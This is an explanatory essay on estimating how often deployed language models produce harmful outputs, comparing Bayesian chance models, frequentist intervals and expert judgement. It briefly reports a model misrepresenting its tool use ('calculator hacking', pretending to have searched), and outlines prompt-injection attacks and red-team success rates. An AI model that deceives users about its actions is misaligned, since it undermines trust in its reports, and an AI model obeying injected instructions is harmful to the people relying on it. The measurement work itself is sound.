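# Estimating how often a deployed AI model produces harmful outputs: updated chance models and expert judgement

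## What is estimated, and the two ways of estimating it

The harmful-output rate of a language model is the number of harmful outputs it produces divided by a stated total, such as the number of conversations or users. A language model is a program that generates text in reply to text. Many current models can also search the web, run code or send messages on a user's behalf. Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests and add filters, but some harmful outputs still get through, and people query these models billions of times a day. A developer deciding on a release, an auditor checking the developer's claims or a regulator setting a limit may therefore want to estimate this rate.

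There are two broad ways to estimate how often a deployed model produces harmful outputs. An analyst can assume that harmful outputs have an unknown long-run frequency and revise an estimate of it as counts come in, or experts can state a probability directly from what they know. One view is that the first method is worth the extra work when someone plans to revise the number later, and that expert judgement is enough otherwise.

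### Harmful outputs and jailbreaks

A harmful output is a response or action by the model that a stated policy classes as harmful. Without the policy, two people can read the same answer and classify it differently. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests each new model on prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model, counts a response as harmless if it did not facilitate the harm requested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tracked 20 categories of disallowed content, such as sexual content, and misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. Under both policies, an output can count as harmful even if nobody is harmed.

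A grader, which may be a person or another model, then labels each output as harmful or not. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a grader model that scores answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. A lower cut-off could have raised its figures but not lowered them. Human graders also differ. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies in mental-health conversations agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time.

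Grading errors matter more as harmful outputs become rarer. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 1 output in 10,000 is harmful and the grader wrongly flags 1 harmless output in 1,000. Among 10,000 outputs, it will flag about ten harmless ones and at most one harmful one, so the rate calculated from the raw count will be roughly eleven times the true rate.

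A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards exist to prevent. Anthropic uses the word for deliberate attempts at circumvention, including prompts, custom software built around the model, and chains of several models working together. Many harmful outputs involve no jailbreak. Angell and colleagues gave five models plainly worded harmful requests, and every model complied with some of them. Williams and colleagues describe "calculator hacking", in which a model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This misaligned action does not depend on a user trying to provoke it.

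### The total behind a rate

The same events give different rates depending on the total they are divided by. In each row below, one group of researchers counted the same kind of event in two ways.

| What they counted | One total | Another total |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania in ChatGPT users (OpenAI) | 0.01% of messages | 0.07% of weekly users |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 0.03% of messages | 0.15% of weekly users |
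| Successful hidden-instruction attacks on Claude Opus 5 in coding tasks (Anthropic) | 0.56% of attempts | 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Successful hidden-instruction attacks on Claude Opus 5 in a public-competition test set (Anthropic) | 0.2% within one attempt | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Harmful answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model (Angell and colleagues) | 1.6% of requests, with one answer each | 74.0% of requests, with 10,000 answers each |

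The first two rows concern signs shown by users, not harmful outputs by the model, but the same arithmetic applies. A user sends many messages in a week, and one message with such a sign is enough to count that user. Someone can therefore correctly report a larger figure by using the share of users or a smaller one by using the share of messages.

A turn is a user's message and the model's reply. Converting the chance of a harmful output per turn into a chance per conversation requires assumptions. If turns are independent and each has the same chance *p* of a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output in *k* turns is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is close to *kp* for small *p*. Under these assumptions, a chance of 1 in 100,000 per turn becomes about 1 in 10,000 per ten-turn conversation.

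Real conversations do not fit the assumption well. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI says its safeguards can become less reliable as an exchange grows longer. ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against the safeguards. The chance of a harmful output per turn then rises as the conversation continues, so an estimate from short exchanges understates the risk in long ones.

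The attack figures depart from the formula in the other direction. A hidden-instruction attack, or prompt injection, places a malicious instruction in material that the model reads during a task, such as an email or a web page. In the coding test, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. If all the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, an attacker with a success rate of 0.56% per attempt would have breached about 27 of them. Anthropic counted 13, so the successes must have clustered in the weaker scenarios. No fixed factor converts a rate per attempt into a rate per scenario, so it is safer to count in the unit that the decision requires.

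The sampling method can also implicitly determine the unit being counted. Williams and colleagues drew user turns at random from ChatGPT traffic, and their grader labelled only the model's final reply. Harmful replies earlier in the conversation do not count, and longer conversations are more likely to be sampled because they have more turns. In Anthropic's tests of longer conversations, by contrast, one bad reply can cause the whole conversation to be marked as a failure. On suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 5 gave a harmless response to 99.28% of single risky prompts but behaved appropriately throughout only 69% (±9 points) of conversations. The two tests differ in material and marking, so the gap does not measure the effect of length alone.

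The number of harmful outputs also depends on how much the model is used. Angell and colleagues point out that a chance of one in a million per query, at a million queries a day, yields one harmful output a day on average. The probability of at least one on a given day is about 63%. An incident report records a harmful event that someone noticed and chose or was obliged to report. It adds to the count of harmful events but doesn't give the total number of queries.

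### Ordinary use and deliberate attack

The rate in ordinary use covers everything that users do with a model, including the few who try to break it. An attack success rate covers only attempts to break it. Let *a* be the share of conversations that are attacks, *s* the share of attacks that succeed, and *u* the rate in all other conversations. The overall rate per conversation is then

*r* = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *u*.

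If 1 conversation in 1,000 is an attack and 2% of attacks succeed, attacks add 2 harmful conversations per 100,000. If the number of attackers doubles, attacks add about 4, even though the model has not changed. A developer who knows *s* from tests also needs *a* and *u* to work out *r*, and both depend on who the users are.

Many published test results lie somewhere between the two. OpenAI scored a GPT-5 model at 91% compliance with its desired behaviour on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The company had picked cases likely to go wrong, and it warns that error rates on such tests are "not representative of average production traffic" (what real users send). The remaining 9% is therefore not an estimate of how often such conversations fail in daily use. Anthropic's main figure for Claude Opus 5 has a similar limit. The model gave a harmless response to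 96.34% of single harmful prompts when reached directly through the programming interface, and to 98.54% in the claude.ai product, which adds a standing set of instructions to every conversation. Both figures are percentages of harmful requests. Both also leave out the monitoring that Anthropic adds in real use, so they describe the model more than the service around it.

Even the number of attempts may be hard to define when attackers are skilled. One outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 100 hours attacking Claude Opus 5's safeguards against cyber misuse and completed one of the set tasks, while another, 10a Labs, spent around 16 hours and completed none. These results are useful evidence about effort, but they don't give a rate per conversation. An attacker can also keep trying until something works, so the chance of success within a given number of attempts is a better guide to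 that threat than the chance per attempt.

### Chance, subjective probability and updating

A chance is the fraction of harmful outputs in an unlimited series of similar cases. Singpurwalla (2008), in *On the Quantification of Uncertainty and Enhancing Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, describes it as the limit of a relative frequency, fixed for all time and never observed. An analyst can observe only the rate in a finite sample, which serves as an estimate of the chance.

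A subjective probability is a number that expresses an assessor's degree of belief, given what they know. Two assessors can hold different probabilities without either having miscalculated, and an assessor can change theirs after learning something new. Flage, Aven and colleagues, in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, explain what a subjective probability means by comparing it to a bet or to a draw from an urn. An assessor who puts the probability of a harmful output in the next conversation at 1 in 10,000 would be willing to buy or sell, for one cent, a ticket that pays 100 euros if it happens. In the urn comparison, the assessor is as uncertain about the harmful output as about randomly drawing the only red ball from an urn of 10,000 balls.

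An assessor who is uncertain about a chance can describe that uncertainty with a probability distribution over its possible values. The prior is this distribution before taking the data into account, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. The analyst updates the prior to the posterior using Bayes' rule. For each possible value of the chance, the analyst multiplies its prior probability by the probability of getting the observed data if that value were the true one, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. This shifts probability towards the values that make the observed data more likely. How far the distribution moves depends on the prior weight, which is the number of observations that the prior counts for in the update.

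### Three positions behind a two-way label

The usual label for the choice of method, "frequentist or expert", is misleading for harmful outputs because it combines two different uses of expert judgement. Singpurwalla makes much the same distinction, between a frequentist approach that needs hard data and a Bayesian approach that takes its probabilities from experts.

A frequentist analyst counts harmful outputs in a sample and reports the rate with a confidence interval. The analyst treats the true chance of a harmful output as fixed but unknown, and assigns no probabilities to its possible values. The procedure for calculating a 95% interval would capture the true chance in about 95 of 100 repeated samples, but the 95% doesn't describe any single interval. The method needs data, preferably a lot. Before release, the new model has no user traffic to count, and after release, even a large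 sample can miss a rare failure. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which would probably not appear in a sample of 1 million.

In a chance model, the assessor puts a prior over the unknown chance of a harmful output and updates it with Bayes' rule as counts of harmful outputs arrive. The prior may come from experts, from tests or from an earlier model's record. Flage and colleagues introduce the chance model for events that the assessor judges exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to the probabilities. The quantity of interest is a frequency, but the reasoning is Bayesian throughout. Risk analysts sometimes call this combination "probability of frequency".

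In direct assignment, an expert states a subjective probability for the event itself, without modelling an underlying chance. For example, the expert might state P(*A*) = 0.0001, where *A* is a harmful output in the next conversation. A group can also do this through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probabilities.

A chance model can give the same single number as expert judgement. If the chance *p* were known, the probability of *A* would be *p*. Since it is unknown, the assessor averages over the prior *F*, so that P(*A*) = ∫ *p* d*F*(*p*). The two methods can therefore agree exactly on the day of release, and their usefulness differs only when new evidence arrives.

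### An invented example

In this invented example, a developer is about to release a model. An expert who has seen the test results estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that a conversation will contain a harmful output. In the first week after release, the developer randomly samples 100,000 conversations from ordinary use, and a grader finds 3 that contain a harmful output. The grader judges harm by the same policy the expert had in mind and, for simplicity, makes no mistakes. A conversation counts once however many harmful replies it contains.

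If the expert's figure of 1 in 10,000 were right, the developer would have expected about 10 such conversations in the sample of 100,000. The sample contained 3, a rate of roughly 1 in 33,000. A frequentist would report that rate with a confidence interval and leave out the expert's opinion. An analyst using a chance model would combine the expert's opinion with the observed data, but would first have to ask how confident the expert was in the original figure. If the developer had only the probability the expert assigned directly, the estimate would stay at 1 in 10,000 until the expert gave a new one.

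The expert in the example gave the developer only a number, 1 in 10,000, for the chance of a harmful output. That figure might have come from years of work on similar models or from an afternoon's guess, and the developer can't tell which. Flage and colleagues point out that, in general, two equal probabilities can be based on very different knowledge.

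## Theory: when a chance model is worth introducing

If the expert in the example had given the developer a distribution over the unknown chance instead of one number, the developer could have seen how confident the expert was in the figure. But a distribution takes more work to produce, and risk analysts disagree about whether the unknown chance refers to anything real. Most of their examples come from industrial plants and hospitals, but their arguments apply to harmful outputs with few changes.

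### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

An assessor who judges cases exchangeable treats their order as irrelevant. If one of three conversations contains a harmful output, the assessor thinks the harmful one is equally likely to have come first, second or third. The same reasoning applies to longer series and any number of harmful conversations.

The judgement may hold for one unit but not another. It is much more plausible for conversations drawn at random from one week's traffic than for turns within a conversation, where a harmful reply may be more probable at turn 50 than at turn 2.

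Exchangeable cases need not be independent. If the assessor knew the chance and the cases were independent, the result of one conversation would carry no information about the next. An assessor who doesn't know the chance may reasonably think a harmful output in one conversation makes another more probable, since it suggests the model is less safe than people hoped.

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem about such judgements. Suppose that the series could continue without limit and that the assessor judges it exchangeable. Then there is a distribution *F* over numbers *p* between 0 and 1 such that the assessor's probability for any particular sequence of *n* cases, *k* of them harmful, is

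∫ *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*) d*F*(*p*).

Someone who believed in a fixed but unknown chance *p*, and held the distribution *F* over it, would use the same formula. The assessor doesn't have to share that belief, but judging that order makes no difference commits them to reasoning as if there were an unknown chance. For a single case that turns out harmful, *n* and *k* are both 1 and the formula becomes P(*A*) = ∫ *p* d*F*(*p*), which is the mean of *F*.

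The condition that the series could continue without limit is necessary. Someone who knows that exactly one of 100 logged conversations is harmful will consider every order equally probable, but if the first conversation is harmful, the second can't be, and no distribution over a chance gives that result. The error from using a chance model anyway is negligible when the sample is small compared with the traffic it comes from.

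De Finetti denied that objective probabilities exist. *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, a Bayesian Spectacles blog post on the preface to his 1974 book, quotes his view that the "objective" definitions of probability are useless in themselves but valid as an auxiliary device. Singpurwalla describes the resulting link between probability and chance, in which a probability is a two-sided bet about the unknown chance.

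### Probability of frequency

Risk analysts usually trace the "probability of frequency" approach to a 1981 paper by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who defined risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. Aven (2010) explains in *A conceptual framework for risk assessment and risk management* that where analysts can imagine similar situations repeating, they treat the probability in the triplet as an unknown relative frequency and put a prior over it.

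After updating the prior, the analyst uses the posterior to derive probabilities for things people can observe, as Aven and Zio explain in *Some considerations on the treatment of uncertainties in risk assessment* (2010). This scheme involves two kinds of uncertainty: variation between cases, which would remain even if the analyst knew *p* exactly, and uncertainty about *p* itself, which more data can reduce.

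A full analysis often breaks *p* into parts. Aven and Eidesen, in *A predictive Bayesian approach to risk analysis in health care* (2007), write this as *p* = *f*(*q*), where *q* is a set of parameters such as the chances of human error or of a failed safety barrier. The overall rate of harmful conversations, *r* = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *u*, has the same form if the analyst treats its terms as long-run values. The analyst would put a distribution on the share of conversations that are attacks (*a*), the share of attacks that succeed (*s*) and the share of other conversations that are harmful (*u*). A computer would then draw a value from each distribution and calculate *r*, thousands of times. The spread of the results expresses the uncertainty about *r*.

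Such an analysis can show where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose tests put *s* at 2%, but attacks could plausibly make up anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 conversations. Attacks would then add between 0.2 and 20 harmful conversations per 100,000, and further tests of *s* would do little to narrow that range.

### The objection that the parameters are fictional

Aven and Eidesen reject this approach, arguing that it concentrates on fictional parameters, that discussing uncertainty in those parameters obscures the message of the analysis, and that the work is too complex for practical use. The chance that an operation fails, for example, is the proportion of failures in an infinite population of similar operations, and no such population exists. They also ask what "similar" means, and whether the population includes other hospitals, other countries and other procedures. An analyst of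 harmful outputs likewise has to decide whether to include other languages, later versions of the model and next year's users.

A full analysis may require hundreds of parameter distributions and produce intervals too wide to support a conclusion. Aven and Eidesen argue that the approach "creates uncertainties, not inherent in the system being studied".

Their alternative, the predictive approach, assigns probabilities only to quantities that someone could observe. In one example, an accident occurs during a hospital operation when a hazardous situation arises and two safety barriers fail. The assessor predicts 20 hazardous situations from general statistics, then assigns a probability of 0.1 that the first barrier fails and 0.4 that the second fails given that the first has. The prediction is 20 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.8, or about one accident. A developer could predict next month's harmful outputs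 in the same way, by multiplying the predicted number of harmful requests by the probability that the model complies and the probability that a filter misses the reply.

In a second example, closer to the dispute about chances, a patient must choose between an established treatment and a new one, and experts assess both.

| | Established treatment | New treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted successes among 100 patients | 90 | 95 |
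| 90% prediction interval | 85 to 95 | 70 to 99 |
| Probability of success for this patient | 0.90 | 0.97 |

These figures all concern observable events, but the intervals still depend on a judgement about something like a chance. If the experts knew that the established treatment had a success chance of 0.90, ordinary variation among 100 patients would give an interval of about 85 to 95, which is the interval in the table. A known chance of 0.95 for the new treatment would give roughly 91 to 98. The experts' interval for the new treatment goes down to 70, and the extra width must come from doubt about how well the treatment works in general. An analyst using a chance model would express that doubt in the prior.

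The two approaches become more alike as the group grows. By de Finetti's theorem, an assessor's distribution for the proportion of harmful outputs in a very long exchangeable series is nearly the same as *F*. A widely used language model answers so many queries that next month's proportion closely approximates a long-run fraction, and a developer with enough graders could in principle observe it. The charge of fiction is therefore weaker for such a model than for one operation at one hospital, although the assessor must still decide which cases count as similar.

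Other writers have defended unknown probabilities on practical grounds. Kozine (2018), in *On a true value of risk*, quotes de Finetti's view that speaking of unknown probabilities "must be forbidden as meaningless", but lists several theorists, including Kaplan and Garrick, who found them useful. Kozine argues that an analyst who applies Bayes' rule assumes that a true value exists. De Finetti's theorem weakens that claim, because an assessor can get the same revised probabilities from a judgement of exchangeability alone.

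Kozine also notes that an analyst can always reduce a two-layer Bayesian model to one layer by averaging over the upper one. Aven and Eidesen accept this, but ask why anyone should bring in uncertainty about *p* to assess the outcome for one patient, which is a fair question in that case.

### The purpose argument

Whether the extra layer is worth adding depends on what the analysis is for. In another invented example, two assessors, Anna and Ben, estimate how often a model will produce a certain kind of harmful output. Anna is sure that the chance is 1 in a million per query. Ben thinks it 90% probable that the model can't produce the output at all, and 10% probable that the chance is 1 in 100,000 per query. The mean of Ben's distribution is 0.1 × 1/100,000, which is also 1 in a million.

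For the next query alone, Anna and Ben give the same probability and would accept the same bets. Ben's probability depends only on the mean of *F*, so he could have stated 1 in a million directly, without specifying a distribution.

Anna's and Ben's probabilities diverge once results come in. If the next query produces the harmful output, Anna's probability for the query after it stays at 1 in a million. Ben learns that the model can produce the output, so his probability rises tenfold to 1 in 100,000. If the first million queries are all harmless instead, Anna's probability again stays the same, while Ben's falls to about 1 in 20 billion.

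In general, the probability of a second harmful output after a first is

P(*A*₂ | *A*₁) = ∫ *p*² d*F*(*p*) / ∫ *p* d*F*(*p*).

The numerator depends on both the mean and the spread of *F*. Longer records involve higher powers of *p*, so the result depends on more of the shape of *F*. An expert who has stated only the mean has not specified how the estimate should change with the counts.

These steps support choosing a method according to whether analysts intend to update. Parts of this argument appear in different papers. Aven and Kvaløy (2002), in *Implementing the Bayesian paradigm in risk analysis*, call for a pragmatic view in which analysts assign some probabilities without specifying priors over parameters. Aven and Eidesen advise against introducing unknown parameters "when not required". In their example of two safety barriers, they see no need for updating because the assigned probabilities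 already include all the relevant information.

In a 2010 paper, Aven supports chance models by writing that probability models "coherently and mechanically facilitate the updating of probabilities", though analysts need to justify them. Aven then analyses a liquefied natural gas plant near Stavanger, first without chances, because the analysts find them hard to interpret and see no value in the extra complexity. The analysts assign a probability of 0.005 to a gas release, follow the possible ignitions and arrive at a probability of 0.0007 that anyone outside the plant dies. A single plant with so few expected releases will produce hardly any counts to learn from, so the purpose argument also favours leaving chances out.

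Aven and Eidesen go further than the purpose argument. They say that even when new observations arrive, analysts will often need to rethink the whole information basis instead of formally updating their probabilities. They make an exception for an unknown but real quantity that repeated measurements help to estimate, such as a patient's state of health. The number of harmful conversations in last month's traffic is such a quantity, and a grader's labels on a sample are the measurements. A developer could therefore update an estimate of that number consistently with the predictive approach.

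Aven (2020), in *Bayesian analysis*, concludes that risk analysis has a wider scope than Bayesian analysis. On that view, choosing well between a chance model and a direct assignment is only part of a risk assessment.

### When many outputs are at stake

The shape of *F* can matter even if nobody ever updates, because a developer is rarely interested in only one query. The purpose argument is therefore too simple. The table shows what Anna's and Ben's views imply for the next million queries, assuming that queries are independent once the chance is fixed.

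| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the next query gives a harmful output | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected harmful outputs in a million queries | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of at least one in a million queries | 63% | 10% |
| Probability of five or more in a million queries | 0.4% | 9.7% |

The probability of at least one harmful output in *n* queries is 1 − ∫ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*F*(*p*). For Anna, this is 63%, as in the earlier example of a million queries a day. Ben assigns a 90% probability to no harmful outputs, however many queries there are. In the remaining 10% of cases, he expects about ten harmful outputs, and at least one is almost certain.

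For any given mean, the probability of at least one harmful output is highest when the chance is known. An analyst who treats Ben's mean as a known chance will therefore overstate the probability of at least one harmful output, and can badly understate the probability of many. This could change a regulator's decision, because Anna's assessment is more worrying if a single harmful output would be a catastrophe, while Ben's is more worrying if the harm is tolerable once but serious in quantity.

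The predictive approach has the same difficulty, because analysts who avoid chances still have to say how the cases depend on one another. In the hospital example, Aven and Eidesen give a 90% interval of 10 to 100 for the number of hazardous situations and use the same barrier probabilities to derive an interval of 0 to 4 accidents. The upper limit of 4 is the average number of accidents for 100 hazardous situations (100 × 0.04). If each of those situations led to an accident independently with probability 0.04, more than four accidents would occur about 37% of the time. If the barriers tended to fail together, for instance because of one badly trained team, the number of accidents could be much higher.

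This objection does not rule out a direct assignment if the expert assesses the right event. Ben could state a 10% probability of at least one harmful output in the next million queries, and that would be enough for a decision that depends only on that event. If the developer also wants figures for a day, a year, and five or more outputs, Ben has to produce several probabilities that are consistent with each other, which is easier if he calculates them all from one *F*. A direct assignment is therefore suitable only when there is no updating and one probability for one well-chosen event is enough.

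### Equal probabilities on unequal knowledge

Anna and Ben give the same probability for the next query, based on different beliefs. Risk analysts write P(*A*|*K*) instead of P(*A*) to show that a probability depends on the assessor's background knowledge *K*, which includes data, models and assumptions. Aven and Eidesen use this notation to answer the complaint that a single number doesn't show how vague the assessor's knowledge is. They say the assessor should always report *K* along with the number.

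Flage and colleagues compare a process that nobody has observed with the toss of a coin that nobody has tested or has reason to think is biased. Most people would assign a probability of one half in both cases. The assessor might spread *F* evenly between 0 and 1 for the unknown process, but *F* would cluster around one half for the coin. The statistician Dennis Lindley suggested writing the two probabilities as 1/2 and 100/200 to show the difference in confidence. This notation needs two numbers, whereas a chance model already contains the same information in *F*.

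However, *F* also depends on *K*. Aven gives the example of a risk analyst in the 1970s who assigns a 1% probability that a diver on offshore oil projects will develop health problems over the next 30 years. The figure matched what people knew at the time, but many divers later became seriously ill. A distribution clustered around 1% would have rested on the same poor understanding of diving. For a language model, *K* might include the assumptions that the grader applies the policy correctly, that next month's users will resemble this month's and that nobody will discover a new kind of jailbreak. An analyst can turn some of these into further unknowns with their own distributions, but *K* will always contain other assumptions.

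Flage and colleagues offer rough criteria for judging the strength of *K*. They class it as weak if the assumptions are strong simplifications, reliable data are missing, experts disagree or the phenomena are poorly understood. They class it as strong only if the assumptions are reasonable, reliable data are plentiful, experts broadly agree and the phenomena are well understood. They also recommend checking how much the result would change if an assumption failed. By these criteria, a developer could have millions of test results before release and still have weak knowledge of the rate in ordinary use, because the test prompts came from the developer and not from users.

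Some Bayesians would prefer to express all of this uncertainty as probabilities. French (2025), in *Bayesian Statistics in Scientific Induction*, quotes Lindley's position that uncertainty about every unknown quantity should be described by numbers that obey the rules of probability. French would like this to be possible but argues that it is not. If he is right, a developer who uses a chance model should write down *K* as carefully as one who asks an expert for a number.

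### Revising a number without a rule

An expert can also revise a direct assignment by reconsidering it when *K* changes. The gas plant near Stavanger shows how large such a revision can be. The operator obtained a first risk assessment before engineering studies began, and the engineering contractor later produced an updated one that reflected the design details. The estimated frequency of accidents with at least 100 deaths was 56 times as high in the updated assessment. Aven takes this comparison from the risk researcher Jan Erik Vinnem and uses it to show how much the background knowledge differed.

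The revision may have been justified, but nobody could have calculated the factor of 56 from the first figure, and a reader with only the two figures can't tell whether a factor of 10 would have been more reasonable. The same applies to the expert who put the chance of a harmful conversation at 1 in 10,000 before the developer found 3 in a sample of 100,000. The expert could keep the old figure or move all the way to 1 in 33,000 without contradicting anything they had said before. This would give a developer who wanted a low estimate some room to encourage one.

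A person's probability can change without new evidence. Singpurwalla notes that a change of psychological disposition may be enough, and recommends questioning an expert more than once to test whether the answers are consistent. With a chance model, the analyst can write down the prior *F* before the counts arrive. The prior, the model and the data then determine the new estimate, and an auditor can repeat the calculation. The auditor would still need to check that *F* was sensible and that nobody had replaced it after seeing the data.

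A developer can check an expert's direct revisions to some extent by comparing many of the expert's forecasts with what later happened. Singpurwalla also advises analysts to run frequentist methods alongside Bayesian ones for calibration wherever they have hard data. But these checks come late, and a single forecast of a rare event provides little evidence of the expert's accuracy. An expert could instead state in advance what the new probability would be after 0, 1, 2 or more harmful outputs. If the expert judged the cases exchangeable and did this consistently for every possible record, the answers would fully specify *F*.

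### Attackers who adapt and models that change

A chance model has this advantage only if the cases are close to exchangeable, which may not be true for harmful outputs. If a month's log of conversations contained 30 successful jailbreaks, all in the last two days, an assessor would probably expect more the next day than if the 30 had been spread across the month. An assessor who expects this thinks the order matters, and so doesn't judge the conversations exchangeable. Such patterns can arise because attackers copy a jailbreak that works, the developer blocks it, or a new version of the model has different weaknesses.

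Singpurwalla discusses a similar problem in terrorism. Analysts don't regard terrorist attacks as repeatable events, and adversaries change their actions over time, so the analysts have to keep reassessing the probabilities. He recommends using subjective probabilities and suggests decision trees that follow each adversary's moves in turn. Jailbreak attempts are far more numerous than terrorist attacks, which makes some counting possible, but the attackers adapt in both cases. An analyst who pools a year of jailbreak counts as if one chance had produced them could become very confident in a rate that no longer applies.

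The analyst can give each version of the model its own chance and treat deliberate attacks separately from ordinary use. This makes the cases within each group more nearly exchangeable, but it leaves fewer cases in each group, and the analyst must judge how much one version's record should count in estimating the next version's chance. The analyst can also let the chance drift over time, which requires an assumption about how fast it drifts.

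If an auditor draws conversations at random from a completed month's log, the order of the draws carries no information, however much attackers changed their methods during the month. The auditor can therefore treat the sample as exchangeable and use it to update an estimate of that month's rate. To forecast the following month's rate, someone must also judge how similar the attackers, users and model will be to those in the sampled month. If a developer expects an attack technique that nobody has used before, there are no past cases to count, so an expert would have to assign the probability of its success directly.

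## Theory: how counts change the estimate

In the invented example, an expert put the chance of a harmful conversation at 1 in 10,000, and the developer then found 3 harmful conversations in a sample of 100,000. To combine the two, an analyst first has to turn the expert's figure into a prior. Analysts usually choose a beta distribution because updating it takes only addition.

### The beta-binomial update

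A beta distribution spreads probability over the possible values of a chance *p* between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, determine its shape. The density at *p* is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1), and the mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

Suppose the analyst judges *n* conversations exchangeable and *k* of them turn out harmful. For any given *p*, the probability of that record is proportional to *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*). Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior, which gives

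*p*^(*a*+*k*−1) (1 − *p*)^(*b*+*n*−*k*−1).

The posterior is another beta distribution, Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*), with mean (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). Idaho National Laboratory, a US nuclear research centre, calls a family of priors conjugate when the posterior always belongs to the same family, as it does here.

The prior has the same effect as an earlier sample of *a* + *b* conversations, *a* of them harmful, so the prior weight is *a* + *b*. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate *k*/*n*, where the prior mean is weighted by *a* + *b* and the observed rate by the sample size *n*. When the two weights are equal, the posterior mean is halfway between the prior mean and the observed rate.

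Nuclear engineers have used such updates for decades, and the *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003) is a standard reference for them. Course material from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, uses Beta(0.957, 190) as a prior for the chance that equipment fails to start. This prior has a mean of about 1 in 200 and counts as much as data from about 191 attempted starts, so after a few hundred further attempts the estimate would depend mostly on the new data.

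### Prior weight in the invented example

If the analyst gives the expert's figure a weight of 20,000 conversations, the prior is Beta(2, 19,998). After 3 harmful conversations in 100,000, the posterior is Beta(5, 119,995). Its mean is 5/120,000, or about 1 in 24,000. Other weights give very different results, even with the same prior mean.

| Prior | Prior weight | 95% range before the data, per 100,000 | Mean after 3 in 100,000, per 100,000 |
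|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.2, 1,999.8) | 2,000 | 0 to 76 | 3.1 |
| Beta(2, 19,998) | 20,000 | 1.2 to 28 | 4.2 |
| Beta(200, 1,999,800) | 2,000,000 | 8.7 to 11.4 | 9.7 |

If an expert states only a rate of 1 in 10,000, all three priors fit that statement. Depending on which prior the developer chooses, the same data then move the estimate almost all the way to the observed rate or hardly at all. The developer therefore has to ask the expert for more than one number, such as a range.

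Asking an expert for a range is also safer than asking for a weight. An expert might accept a weight of 2,000 as suitably modest without realising what it implies. That prior puts half its probability on chances below about 1 in 100,000, and its mean is 1 in 10,000 only because of a long tail of much higher values.

The analyst can check each prior against the data before relying on it. The probability of finding 3 or fewer harmful conversations in 100,000 was about 20% under the prior with weight 20,000, so the result is unremarkable for that prior. The probability was only about 1% under the prior with weight 2,000,000, which is a reason to ask whether the sample came from the traffic the expert had in mind, or whether the expert was overconfident.

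A frequentist would report 3 per 100,000 with an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8, which excludes the expert's figure of 10. The middle prior in the table gives a 95% posterior interval of 1.4 to 8.5. The two intervals are similar because the sample is five times the prior weight.

The simplest textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails here because it runs from −0.4 to 6.4 per 100,000, and a rate cannot be negative. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against this formula in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, because it relies on the central limit theorem, which holds only for large samples. When harmful outputs are rare, the formula's accuracy depends more on the number of harmful cases than on the sample size, and three cases are too few even among 100,000 conversations.

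### Looking at the counts every week

The posterior from one week becomes the prior for the next. If a second sample of 100,000 contained 6 harmful conversations, the analyst would add 6 to the first parameter and 99,994 to the second to get Beta(11, 219,989), with a mean of 5 per 100,000. Adding both weeks' counts at once gives the same posterior.

If an auditor recalculates an ordinary 95% confidence interval each week and stops when the result is favourable, the 95% guarantee no longer holds. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, notes that stopping an audit according to its results requires a special sequential procedure.

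The beta update doesn't depend on the reason for stopping, as long as that reason depended only on counts already included in it. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends sampling until the posterior intervals reach a width chosen in advance, and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) sets out Bayesian stopping rules for language-model tests. These methods save money on expensive tests, but they don't restore the frequentist guarantee. An auditor whose mandate requires that guarantee would still need the sequential procedure.

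### Events over time

Sometimes a developer knows how many serious events occurred in a period but not how many conversations took place. The model for this case uses a Poisson distribution for the number of events and a gamma prior for their frequency. A Gamma(*a*, *t*₀) prior has mean *a*/*t*₀ and carries the same weight as data from a period of length *t*₀. After *k* events in time *t*, the posterior is Gamma(*a* + *k*, *t*₀ + *t*), with mean (*a* + *k*)/(*t*₀ + *t*).

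The NRC course uses Gamma(1.58, 43.96 reactor-critical years) for the rate at which a nuclear plant loses outside power, which has a mean of roughly one loss in 28 years of operation. For a language model, an analyst who expects one serious incident every two months, and gives that estimate the same weight as four months of data, would start from Gamma(2, 4 months). If one incident occurs in the next six months, the posterior is Gamma(3, 10 months) and the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.3 incidents a month.

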